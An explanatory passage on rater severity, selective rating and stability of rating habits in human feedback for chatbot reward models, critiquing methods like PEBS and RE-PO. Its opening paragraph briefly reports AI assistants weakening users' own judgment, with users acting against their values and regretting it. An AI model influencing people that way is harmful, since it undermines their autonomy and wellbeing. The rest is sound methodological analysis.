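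When users rate a chat may also matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in conversations where an AI assistant might weaken a person's own judgment. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, but the share was much lower than average when there were signs that users had acted on the assistant's output in ways untrue to their own values. Many of these users expressed regret. Someone who rates advice immediately may therefore look more lenient than someone who tries it first.

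### How selective rating looks like severity

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same standards, and each is satisfied with 800 of the 1,000 answers they receive. Ana rates a tenth of her answers regardless of quality, while Ben mostly rates the ones that don't satisfy him.

| User | Satisfying answers rated | Unsatisfying answers rated | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
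| Ana | 10% of 800 | 10% of 200 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Ben | 2% of 800 | 20% of 200 | 16 | 40 | 29% |

The log-odds of a thumbs-up among the rated answers are:

log(thumbs up / thumbs down) = log(satisfying / unsatisfying) − log(rating rate for unsatisfying answers / rating rate for satisfying answers)

The last term is in the same position as severity in the Rasch formula. Ben is ten times as likely to rate an unsatisfying answer as a satisfying one, so the model adds log(10), or about 2.3 logits, to his severity. If he rated only unsatisfying answers, he would give no thumbs-up, so his severity would have no finite estimate.

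Counting the answers that Ben left unrated doesn't solve this. His 16 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down would also fit a user who was satisfied with only 286 answers and rated 5.6% of good and bad answers alike. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) explain in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that, for groups of conversations on the same topic, there are three unknowns, which are the share of good answers and the rates at which good and bad answers are rated. The data provide only two useful numbers, the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down.

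Morandi and Viswanathan tested possible corrections by simulating selective thumbs ratings from GPT-4's quality scores for 10,232 responses. In the main test, 62.5% of the responses were good, but only 26.2% of the simulated ratings were positive. Bayesian models without specific assumptions about rating rates missed the true share of good responses by 22 to 33 percentage points. A model with such assumptions estimated it at 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%.

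The simulation gave this last model an advantage because the model assumed that users typically rate about 7% of good answers, which was also the average of the range the researchers used to generate the data. When they simulated users who were equally likely to rate good and bad answers, the model was off by 12.5 points, while the plain average was off by 2.5. The correction therefore depends on knowing in advance how selectively people rate, and applying it to one user would require knowing this about that person.

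Users' follow-up messages provide more data than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, and their automatic labels matched human judgments in 75% of a sample. But people also differ in how readily they complain or say thank you, so this measure still depends on users' habits.

Asking for ratings works better, at least with committed users. In a trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants submitted 96 feedback reports for 111 conversations, and even the least responsive submitted two for every three conversations. Users of an ordinary chatbot would probably respond much less often. A developer could ask them to rate randomly chosen answers and could keep a record of which requests they ignore. If Ben responded to these requests regardless of whether he liked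 the answer, about 80% of his ratings would be positive, the same share as Ana's.

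## Are rating habits stable over months and years?

Suppose a company uses anchor responses to measure Ben's severity and finds that he rates them 10 points lower than most users do. That measurement is useful next year only if Ben still rates the same way. If he was having a bad month, adding 10 points to his later scores would introduce an error.

### Lasting and passing severity

A user's offset at time t has three parts:

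offset at time t = lasting part + trend × time + occasion part

The rater trait is the part of Ben's rating habits that lasts. The trend is slow change, such as Ben becoming stricter as he gets used to good answers. The occasion part is whatever affects his ratings for one evening or week, including his mood.

Leaving the trend aside for now, the reliability of the trait is the share of the differences between users that lasts:

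reliability = variance of lasting parts / (variance of lasting parts + variance of occasion parts)

Suppose the lasting parts of users' true offsets have a variance of 64 and the parts specific to an occasion have a variance of 36. The reliability is then 64%, and users' true offsets on two occasions have a correlation of 0.64. If some users become stricter and others more lenient, the correlation falls as the gap between the occasions grows. But if everyone becomes 10 points stricter, the correlation doesn't change. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a score of 60 still means what it did a year ago.

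A company also has to estimate each offset from a limited number of ratings. If a user's scores vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 23 points, as in the earlier anchor example, estimating the offset from 46 ratings adds an error variance of about 11.5.

| Ratings from each user | Share of variance that reflects the trait |
|---|---|
| 46 ratings in one session | 57% |
| Unlimited ratings in one session | 64% |
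| 46 ratings spread over five separate days | 77% |

With these invented variances, spreading the same ratings over five days helps more than collecting unlimited ratings in one evening.

### Appraisers and examiners

The psychologist J. P. Guilford argued in 1954 that leniency is a stable characteristic of the rater and not just a product of the rating scale and the situation. *Stability of Rater Leniency* (Kane, Bernardin and colleagues, 1995) tested this in three real appraisal settings and found that leniency was relatively stable. According to *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency* (McNeal, 2019), the samples covered police sergeants, patrol officers and nurses, and leniency accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in ratings, though this figure measures the size of the effect rather than how long it lasted.

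Leniency was also stable among 178 business students who rated their group members on three projects, according to *Rater leniency and performance appraisal discomfort*. A questionnaire about the students' discomfort with appraising people helped predict who would be lenient.

A stable habit can still shift when the purpose of the rating changes. McNeal cites a review of 22 studies in which ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher when the appraisal had consequences than when it was for development or research. Ben might also rate more generously, or more strictly, once he learns that his thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings change how the chatbot answers him.

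A much longer record comes from an examination in histology, the study of tissue under the microscope. In *A Longitudinal Study of Judge Leniency*, Lunz followed 57 judges through 17 sittings between 1987 and 1996. Each judge took part in six sittings on average. Lunz first applied the many-facet Rasch model to all the sittings at once, which put 4,683 candidates and 53 projects on one scale. Lunz then kept those values fixed and re-estimated each judge's severity for each sitting, on a scale from 0 (most lenient) to 100 (most severe).

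| Judge | Sittings | Average severity | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 13 | 64 | Stayed within 20 points of the average |
| 5 | 13 | 27 | Stayed within 20 points of the average |
| 6 | 10 | 43 | Varied little after the first several sittings |
| 7 | 10 | 43 | Tended to vary at each sitting |

Judge 38's severity stayed within a 10-point range, even though the judge graded three sittings in a row and then missed four. Two other judges moved from relatively severe to relatively lenient. An examination board could therefore rely on an old severity estimate for some judges but not for others.

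Lunz chose these judges as illustrations and doesn't report a reliability for the whole group. The method could also miss a change that all the judges shared. If they all became more lenient in 1994, the 1994 candidates would appear better in the first analysis. Lunz found no significant differences in average ability between sittings, which makes a large shared change less likely.

The same manager may remain the most severe even if managers' severity changes irregularly over time. *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points* describes a study by Hung and Wang (2012) in which five managers assessed 238 workers on four occasions. The managers' severity followed no predictable pattern, but the same manager was always the most severe.

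The comparison assumes that workers were equally good in every department, but that manager may also have had weaker staff. Ben's low average is ambiguous in the same way, no matter how long it lasts.

### Scale use in surveys

Survey researchers have measured habits of scale use over longer periods. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) examines how consistently people in a German panel study chose extreme answers and agreed with statements regardless of content. The analysis used random sets of questions from a large pool, which reduces the influence of people's opinions on any one subject. On average, lasting differences between people accounted for 49–59% of the variance in these habits.

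In the simple model above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5–0.6 between two occasions. If the habit follows a bell curve, someone in the more extreme half of participants on one occasion has a 66–70% chance of being in that half on the other. This is well above the 50% expected by chance, but a developer who relied on the old measurement would still misjudge many people.

*The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, by Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert, found an important stable component in people's habits of agreeing, disagreeing, choosing the midpoint and choosing extremes. The same people answered two questionnaires a year apart. The questionnaires had no questions in common, so participants couldn't produce the same pattern just by repeating their earlier answers.

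The evidence is less consistent for the tendency to agree. Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A new model for Acquiescence*, cite several studies that found it stable over months or years and others that found rather low consistency. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves and their opinions, so someone who gives extreme answers in a survey may not give extreme scores to a chatbot. Halo effects may persist less than scale use, since Murphy and Anhalt found little stability in halo when raters saw new behaviour.

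### Film ratings over several years

Film ratings are closer to long-term chatbot feedback, because customers rate many different things in the course of ordinary use. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), Yehuda Koren modelled about 100 million ratings that Netflix customers had given between 1999 and 2005. His model splits a customer's offset much as we did above:

offset on day t = lasting offset + slope × time deviation + offset for that day

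The time deviation is the number of days between the rating and the average date of the customer's ratings, raised to the power of 0.4, with a minus sign if the rating came before that date. A gap of 100 days counts as 6.3 and a gap of 400 days as 11.0, so the modeled change slows down as the gap grows. Each customer has a separate slope, which lets one become stricter while another becomes more lenient.

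Koren started with a model in which films' average ratings could change over time but customers' offsets could not. Its typical prediction error was 0.9771 stars on a five-star scale. Letting each customer's offset drift slowly reduced the error to 0.9731, and adding a separate offset for each customer on each day reduced it to 0.9605. The daily offsets reduced the error about three times as much as the slow drift did.

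Koren found that a customer's ratings on a single day tended to cluster around one value. Possible reasons include the customer's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, and several people sharing an account. A company can't use one day's offset to predict next month's ratings, but estimating it prevents one unusual day from distorting the estimates of the customer's lasting offset and tastes.

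Netflix had two advantages over a chatbot company. Many customers rated the same films, which provided linkage, and the films did not change. A chatbot gives each user different answers, and its developer regularly replaces the model that generates them.

### Severity that depends on the previous response

Severity can also change from one rating to the next. An average answer may look poor after an excellent one. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, allow for this by making a rater's severity depend on the quality of whatever they rated just before:

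current severity = usual severity + contrast × quality of the previous response + chance variation

The contrast can be positive or negative, and each rater has their own. Suppose Ana has a usual severity of 0 and a contrast of 0.5, and rates the response of quality 1 from the worked example. Ignoring chance variation, her expected scores are:

| Quality of the previous response | Ana's current severity | Expected score (0–2) |
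|---|---|---|
| 2 (good) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 (average) | 0 | 1.40 |
| −2 (poor) | −1 | 1.71 |

After a good response, Ana gives the same expected score as Ben, whose severity is always 1. If the contrast were negative, she would instead be more lenient after a good response.

The model also includes a smooth curve for discrimination, which is how well raters distinguish high quality from low, at each position in the sequence. All raters share this curve, which can rise as they gain practice and fall as they tire. It does not describe changes in severity.

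Mignemi and colleagues fitted the model to ratings from 100 people who each smelled ten odours at home. The analysis combined ratings of how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible each odour was. The multiplier for discrimination rose from about 0.86 for the first odour to about 1.10 between the eighth and ninth, then fell slightly to 1.05. People seemed to get better at telling the odours apart with practice.

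Including rating order improved the model's fit only slightly, from 9,660 to 9,646 on a measure where lower values are better. Two other groups of terms, added earlier, had together lowered the value by about 1,500. One group allowed each person to react differently to each odour, much as a user might prefer a particular response, and the other allowed an odour to rate unusually high or low on one quality.

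Ten odours were also too few to measure one person's contrast reliably. Some estimates were above 1 or below −1, but their 95% intervals still included 0.

Mignemi and colleagues distinguish their approach from models of severity drift, in which a rater's usual severity can change over time. A company that wants to follow Ben over a year would need a drift model.

### Inconsistent ratings of language models

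Studies of feedback on language models have covered much shorter periods. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They also report a rate of about 55% in a wider set of roughly 44,000 pairs, but they matched pairs by prompt similarity, so the wider set may include different answers to the same prompt, which can deserve different scores. Neither figure shows whether a person's severity lasts for months, because PRISM participants gave all their ratings in one short study.

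PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, contains no identical prompts rated twice by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used an indirect measure:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance in random sets of that person's ratings

Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. A person needed at least five ratings in a theme to receive an inconsistency score for it. If Ana's ratings have a variance of 200 within the privacy theme and 400 in random sets of the same size, her inconsistency for privacy is 200/400, or 0.5. A value near 1 means that her ratings vary as much within the theme as they do in general.

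This measure can penalize careful raters. Two prompts about privacy may differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a rater who notices the difference will get a higher value than one who gives both the same score.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points if both halves gave equally many ratings.

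Severity may explain part of the gap. Suppose Ana gives five dangerous prompts 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Someone who ranks them in the same order but is 30 points more severe about harm would give one 90 and four 100s, because the scale ends at 100. This person's ratings would look much more consistent within the theme, even if both people rated with equal care. Comparing people with their own random sets reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

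Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering annotators by consistency changes the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators from the more consistent half, the less consistent half, and the full pool, then compared the majority labels. The more consistent half gave a different label from the full pool for 17 prompts, and the less consistent half did so for 11. The reported 18.6% appears to combine these counts, since 28 is about that share of the dataset's 150 prompts. Keeping only the more consistent half would then change about 11% of labels. A comparison with random halves would show how many borderline prompts change label with any smaller pool. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

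Annotators' age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted little of their inconsistency. Of the remaining variance, about 11% came from differences between annotators that held across themes, 51% came from differences between themes, and the rest was specific to particular combinations of annotator and theme or due to chance.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable individual trait that can be predicted. The evidence that it is hard to predict is stronger than the evidence that it is unstable. A person might be inconsistent for years even if their age and politics don't predict it, and only repeated measurements could show this.

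### Traits and states in Reddit posts

One estimate, based on text rather than ratings, suggests that passing states matter much more than lasting traits. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) collected three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum, and extracted emotional and other psychological features from them. GPT-4o then used these features to answer questionnaires as if it were the user, producing scores for 26 characteristics, such as extraversion and attitudes to risk.

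Lasting differences between people accounted for 26–28% of the variance in these scores, and differences between one person's posts accounted for 72–74%. Harry and colleagues summarize this as "state beats trait", but the 72–74% includes measurement error as well as real changes in state. If error made up 46% of the total variance and traits made up 27%, states would also make up 27%.

Much of the variation between posts could be error. Harry and colleagues argue against a large role for error because the shares were similar for all 26 characteristics and for both methods, but the two methods' scores for the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06. They attribute the low correlation to the methods being calibrated differently, but shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change a correlation.

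The forums also ranged from personal finance to support for people with suicidal thoughts. A person's writing may change more between such forums than their rating severity changes between two ordinary chats, so a developer can't use these figures to estimate how much of Ben's offset will last. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the 49–59% from the German panel, because that study separated out measurement error before estimating the lasting share.

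### Can strain change what raters prefer?

A person's state might affect which response they prefer as well as how severely they rate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators under sustained strain, for example from repeatedly reading about violence or abuse, favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation before any practical advice. They predict that this preference grows with the amount of distressing material an annotator has seen.

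No experiment has yet tested this hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people who compare chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study with 200 prompts and three versions of an open model, but it would only check whether their measures of comforting language work. To test the cause, researchers would need either annotators' individual work histories, which companies don't publish, or an experiment that varies the conditions under which people rate. The hypothesis would look weaker if preferences stayed the same over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

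Asking for choices instead of scores would not remove this effect, because Ben may choose a different answer when strain makes him want comfort.

It is also unclear whether this would be a bias for a personal assistant. Ben may want comfort when he is lonely and blunt advice when he is not. Both preferences are real, and an assistant that learned only his average preference could give him the wrong kind of answer both times.

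### A year with one chatbot

PRISM-X compares what returning participants said they wanted almost two years apart, but a person's wishes could stay the same while their ratings became harsher or more lenient. Neither that comparison nor Raj's test of offsets over time tracks how severely one person rates a chatbot over months of ordinary use.

Ordinary ratings can't easily fill this gap, because the chatbot and the user may both change. Suppose Ben's average score stays at 60 all year. His standards and the quality of the answers may both have stayed the same, or the answers may have improved by 10 points while he became 10 points stricter.

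The company could show Ben the same anchor responses in January and December. If he scores them 60 the first time and 50 the second, his standards have probably risen. But he may have lost his taste for that kind of answer, so the anchors should cover several subjects and styles. Users who joined in December could rate them too, which would help show whether long-term use had changed Ben's standards or the answers had become dated for everyone.

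The faster a person's severity changes, the less weight a company should give to their old ratings. Suppose Ben's usual severity drifts at random from month to month, and each monthly measurement has an error variance of 36 from passing moods and other noise. If a typical monthly drift is 2 points, the best estimate eventually gives the newest month a weight of about 28%. If the typical drift is only half a point, that weight falls to about 8%, and older ratings remain useful for much longer.

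A developer can estimate the drift and the noise by repeating anchors over many months. Two measurements aren't enough, since a 10-point difference between January and December could come from a lasting change or from one bad evening. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person to measure individual consistency, which is a lot for someone who rarely rates anything.

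## What happens when severity is modelled in language-model feedback?

If Ben has rated only a few answers, a company can't tell whether his low scores come from severity or bad luck. It could ignore the scores and treat him as an average rater, or take them at face value and risk labelling him harsh after one bad evening. PEBS, the method Raj tested on PRISM, uses shrinkage as a compromise. It estimates an offset and a slope for each user and pulls both toward the average, more strongly when the user has given few ratings.

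### How PEBS works

The developer first trains a shared reward model on everyone's choices and then leaves it unchanged. A regression for each user fits the straight line from earlier, score = slope × reward + offset + error. The last step shrinks the slope and the offset:

estimate = w × user's own value + (1 − w) × average value

w = trait variance / (trait variance + sampling variance)

For the offset, the trait variance measures how much users' true offsets differ. The sampling variance measures the uncertainty in one user's fitted offset, and equals the noise variance divided by that user's number of ratings. The slope has its own weight, and its sampling variance also depends on which responses the user rated, because a slope is hard to estimate when those responses have similar rewards.

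Suppose the trait variance is 100, the noise variance is 600, and Ben's scores so far are 20 points below average. The last three columns of the table show the expected squared error of the offset, averaged over users.

| Ratings | Weight w | Ben's estimated offset | Error if everyone gets the average offset | Error without shrinkage | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | −7 | 100 | 200 | 67 |
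| 6 | 0.50 | −10 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 24 | 0.80 | −16 | 100 | 25 | 20 |

With three ratings, using Ben's own average is worse than ignoring it, but the shrunken estimate is better than either. With 24 ratings, shrinkage makes little difference.

PEBS estimates the trait variance from the data. If users with 24 ratings each have fitted offsets with a variance of 125, and sampling error is expected to account for 25 of this, the estimated trait variance is 100.

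The values for PRISM are close to those in this example, with a variance of 115.7 for offsets and about 552 for noise. A user who gave 46 scores, the average number, has a weight of about 0.91, so an observed difference of −20 becomes −18. However, 115.7 overstates the trait variance because it also includes moods that lasted throughout a participant's ratings, and it may include differences in the quality of the answers they rated.

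### Results on PRISM

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 users with at least six scores each. For each user, Raj split the scores randomly into five parts, fitted the user's line to four of them and predicted the fifth, repeating this until every part had been predicted.

| Method | Typical error (points out of 100) | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without a fitted line | 27.13 | 6.3% larger |
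| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A line for each user, without shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.02% smaller |
| A line for each user, with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% smaller |

Most of the improvement comes from giving users their own lines. Shrinkage then reduces the error by another 0.4 points.

Random splitting makes prediction easier because it can put scores from the same conversation, which share a subject and probably a mood, in both the fitting and the test data. When Raj left out one whole conversation at a time, the improvement over a single line fell from 8.58% to 5.88%. Predicting the last fifth of each user's scores from the earlier ones gave an improvement of 7.55%. Offsets were therefore fairly stable within the PRISM study, but this test can't show whether they would last for months.

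A company can't replace individual offsets with demographic averages. Raj compared users' offsets and slopes by age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correction for the number of tests, only the gender difference in offsets remained significant, and it explained less than 2% of the variance.

### Most of the gain comes from the user's average score

Offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. Adding slopes to the offsets increased the reduction by about one percentage point.

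Offsets still improved predictions when Raj shuffled the rewards, so most of the gain from PEBS comes from knowing a user's average score.

The implementation Raj describes centres the rewards by subtracting the user's average reward from the reward of each response. A fitted line's offset is then the user's average score. If Ben averages 60, his offset before shrinkage is 60 whether the answers he rated were excellent or terrible. The reward model can't serve as the common yardstick described earlier, because centring removes the differences in average answer quality between users.

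PEBS thus shows that the user's identity helps predict a score, but it does not show that the offset measures severity.

Knowing the offsets perfectly would reduce the single line's typical error only from 25.5 points to about 23.1. Differences in offsets account for roughly 116 of the line's squared error of about 651, so most of the variation is within each person's scores.

### Slopes mix scale use with taste

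A slope depends on more than how widely a user spreads their scores:

slope = correlation between scores and rewards × spread of scores / spread of rewards

Suppose Ana's and Ben's scores both have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the rewards for the responses each of them rates have a standard deviation of 1. Ana's taste is close to the average taste that the reward model has learned, so her scores correlate with the rewards at 0.8. Ben likes step-by-step answers, which the reward model doesn't favour, so his correlation is 0.2. Regressing scores on rewards gives a slope of 16 for Ana and 4 for Ben. Although their scores are equally spread out, the slopes make Ben appear to use a much narrower range of the scale.

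Raj also concludes that the differences in slopes in PRISM come mainly from differences in raters' values rather than noise in their ratings. A slope can therefore contain some information about a user's preferences, but only about how closely the user agrees with the shared reward model. It can't show that Ben likes numbered steps. Correcting for positive slopes and offsets can't change the order of responses, and pair accuracy stayed at 68.34%.

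The correction did change the probabilities the model assigned to its predicted choices. The penalty −log P fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero, so the gain came from a minority of users. Differences in users' slopes must be responsible, because an offset cancels when the model subtracts one of a user's scores from another. Raj instead attributes the gain to users with unusual offsets.

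The reward model's training data also included choices from about 80% of these users. The slopes may therefore work less well for people whose choices were not included.

### A test with shared prompts

PluriHarms allows a fairer comparison of severity. Its 100 annotators gave 15,000 harm ratings to 150 prompts, or one rating per person for every prompt. If Ana's and Ben's averages differ, the prompts can't explain it, but one of them may sincerely consider more things harmful. PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%.

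On this dataset, however, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse. Raj concludes that both corrections are necessary. With centred rewards, the offset result would be surprising, since knowing a person's average rating should nearly always help.

The separate corrections may have failed because this part of the analysis did not centre the rewards, so each user's offset and slope compensated for each other. Suppose a typical reward is 10. Ben's line is 3 × reward + 30, which gives 60, and the average line is 6 × reward + 10, which gives 70. Combining Ben's offset with the average slope gives 90, which is 30 points from Ben's real score, while the average line is only 10 points away. If so, we can't infer anything about how people rate from the failure of the separate corrections.

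### New users

PEBS gave worse predictions than the single line when users had about three ratings, and better ones from five ratings onward. Without shrinkage, users needed 20 ratings before their own lines predicted as well as the single line. Raj therefore recommends using the single line until a user has given five ratings.

Raj attributes the problem near three ratings to the trade-off between bias and variance. But if the method's assumptions and estimated variances were correct, shrinkage would do better on average than the single line even with three ratings, as it does in the earlier table. The failure suggests some of these assumptions don't hold for such small samples. One is that people's offsets and slopes follow bell curves, and a few users who give mostly 1s or 100s may not fit those curves.

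Five ratings can also take a long time to collect. At the rate the Google developers gave their coding assistant a thumbs up or down, an average user would need more than a year and a half.

### Other datasets and reward models

Raj derived a formula that uses the trait and noise variances in a small pilot sample to forecast the gain. The forecast for PRISM was 8.43%, close to the actual 8.58%. For MultiPref, a dataset in which annotators compare responses on a five-point scale, the forecast was 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%.

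Raj's explanation is that five-point judgments don't follow the bell curves the method assumes. Severity should also have little effect on MultiPref, because a harsh annotator is equally harsh on both responses. This would explain the small gain but not the large forecast. An annotator who often picks the response on the left could also have an offset, but it would measure position bias instead of severity.

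PEBS reduced the error on PRISM and PluriHarms with all three reward models that Raj tried. The results were much less stable on HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates responses on coherence, verbosity and three other qualities. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated the five qualities as if they were five raters. Four language models, each trained to predict coherence, gave very different results:

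| Language model | Change in coherence error with PEBS |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% smaller |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20% smaller, but compatible with no change |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 110% larger |
| Llama-3-8B | 171% larger |

When Raj trained the same models to predict verbosity instead, PEBS reduced the coherence error by 42–43% for all four models, but it now increased the verbosity error. The two models with the worst coherence results had predicted nearly the same coherence score for every response. This may have made their slopes unreliable, but Raj doesn't claim to have established the cause.

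These reversals show that a correction can more than double the error if it relies on an unsuitable reward model. A company should therefore test the correction again whenever it replaces its reward model. The reversals don't show that PEBS fails for human raters, because the "raters" were qualities rather than people.

### Training a chatbot with corrected rewards

In one experiment, Raj tuned one version of a chatbot with corrected rewards and another with uncorrected rewards. The uncorrected version collapsed once it had drifted a certain distance from its starting point, but the corrected version did not.

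This may have happened because the shrunken slopes made training more cautious, not because removing severity made the reward more accurate. Tuning balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Giving all users the same smaller slope would test this explanation.

In a separate procedure, Raj relabelled preference pairs with the corrected rewards and trained new chatbots on them. Accuracy on pairs from users who had not taken part in training rose by 8.81 percentage points for a Llama model (one training run) and by 12.90 points for a Mistral model (seven runs).

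Better measurement of severity may not have caused these gains. If both responses in a pair belong to the same user and the slope is positive, the corrected and uncorrected rewards rank them the same way. Relabelling then changes a pair only where the reward model's ranking differs from the user's choice. This may have helped by replacing some careless choices, but may also have replaced some unusual preferences with average ones. A comparison with pairs relabelled by the uncorrected rewards would show how much the correction contributed.

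PEBS is a single-author workshop paper. The finding that users' averages help predict their scores is unsurprising and held across several tests. The gains from retraining are harder to explain, so they need independent confirmation more urgently.

### Offsets in evaluation

Researchers can also use offsets when comparing chatbots, without personalizing anything. In PRISM-X, each participant scored four models in each of four domains, and Kirk and colleagues included an offset for each participant when they analyzed these 16 scores. A harsh participant lowered the scores of all four models, so the offset mainly removes differences between people that would otherwise look like noise.

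Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also estimated severity to compare models, but their raters had scored many of the same summaries or articles. PEBS does not need this overlap, so it is much easier to apply to private chats, but its offsets are much harder to interpret as severity.

### Models with a noise level for each rater

Most other recent reward models with rater terms learn from choices, where severity cancels out. They usually estimate each annotator's reliability, often with a single value for how consistently that person chooses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that one value per person can be too restrictive, since someone may judge recipes reliably and legal advice poorly.

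*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes carelessness differently. Each annotator has a commitment level, the probability of judging a pair carefully instead of picking at random:

P(A over B) = commitment × P(A over B if careful) + (1 − commitment) × 0.5

If a careful user would choose A 99% of the time, a user with a commitment of 0.5 would choose it about 75% of the time. Halving the careful user's consistency instead would lower the figure only to 91%. The commitment model therefore suits people who click without reading, while the consistency model suits people who read the answers but struggle with close decisions.

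Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimated people's consistency from their characteristics in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They trained the reward and consistency terms together on 42,306 pairs from PRISM. Choices alone don't determine the scale, so they fixed the weight of one characteristic.

Liu and colleagues' estimates of consistency rose with age and were higher for people who were somewhat familiar with language models. Fluent English made almost no difference. They interpret higher values as more rational or reliable judgment, but the shared reward may fit some groups' tastes better than others'. Older participants would look more consistent if their preferences were closer to that reward, even if everyone chose with equal care.

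The precision of these estimates is also doubtful because the analysis treats the 42,306 pairs as independent. Only about 1,500 people produced them, and four answers to one prompt can yield six pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal characteristics explained little of annotators' inconsistency in PRISM, as in PluriHarms, though their measure doesn't involve a shared reward.

### When unusual taste looks like an error

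The assumption of a shared reward causes more trouble when a model uses reliability to correct people's choices. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each pair has one true preference and that each annotator reports it correctly with a certain probability. The model calculates its confidence in a choice as follows:

confidence = p × reliability / (p × reliability + (1 − p) × (1 − reliability))

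Here p is the probability that the current language model gives to the annotator's chosen response. Training gives the annotator's choice a weight equal to the confidence, and gives the remaining weight to the opposite choice. The annotator's new reliability is the average confidence across all their choices. These steps repeat as the language model learns.

Suppose Ben has a reliability of 0.8 and picks a step-by-step answer to which the model gives a probability of only 0.1. The confidence in his choice is then 0.31, so training favours the answer he rejected. If all his choices were like this, his reliability would also fall to 0.31, and the confidence in his next such choice would be only 0.05. Ben may have chosen carefully every time, but the method treats his preferences as mistakes and trains the chatbot to do the opposite of what he wants.

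Cao and colleagues prove that their method can recover annotators' true reliabilities under ideal conditions. One condition is that the language model's probabilities match the true preferences, which presupposes that everyone has the same preferences. In their experiments, the method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0 percentage points. This benchmark uses a language model to compare answers, so it can't show whether the method helps people with unusual tastes.

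*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a table of probabilities instead of a single reliability score. For each true answer (A, B or a tie), the table shows how often the annotator reports A, B or a tie. If Ben often declares ties where others see a clear winner, his table can represent this habit.

Huang and colleagues also give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. The weight is lowest, at 0.5, for an even split and highest for a unanimous vote. With one possible setting, a unanimous vote gets 0.98 and a 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.53. This makes sense if disagreement is noise, but two groups of users with opposite tastes would produce the same even split. The method also needs several annotators to compare the same responses, which rarely happens in private chats.

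*REALM* (2026) learns annotators' reliability during fine-tuning and can work with one label per item. Its stated goal is to recover a reference answer, not to model differences between annotators, so it suits questions with a correct answer better than questions of taste.

Individual thresholds are less common in these models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns the thresholds between levels of preference, such as "slightly better" and "much better", but describes one set rather than one for each rater. Yet Ben and Ana could have the same preference and choose different labels for its strength.

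| Method | What it estimates about raters | How a lasting, unusual taste can appear |
|---|---|---|
| PEBS (Raj) | Offset and slope for each user | A flatter slope and larger errors |
| Many-facet model (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish) | Severity and thresholds for each rater | Misfit |
| Consistency model (Liu and colleagues) | Consistency based on personal characteristics | Low consistency, if a whole group shares the taste |
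| RE-PO (Cao and colleagues) | One reliability for each annotator | Mistakes |
| Probability tables (Huang and colleagues) | How each annotator reports wins and ties | Mistakes or disagreement |

None of these methods has a separate term for what an individual user likes. Raj compared PEBS with P-GenRM, a personalized reward model that groups users around learned prototypes and fits a line for each one. When whole conversations were held out, P-GenRM reduced the error in predicting PRISM scores by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS, though it needs more computation for each prediction. Its advantage suggests that users' scores contain patterns that one shared reward and a personal line can't capture. Better predictions alone don't show whether those patterns are preferences, because some could be rating habits that a straight line fits poorly.

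## How much stable personal preference remains in the data?

A model can tailor its answers to a user only if that user's feedback contains enough stable preference to learn from. The PRISM dataset shows signs of such preferences, but they are hard to measure for any one person. So far, learning about individuals has improved models much less than learning from everyone's pooled feedback.

### Weights on shared rewards

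Many personalized reward models describe each user with a short list of weights. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train a reward model to give each response several rewards instead of one, and then combine them differently for each user:

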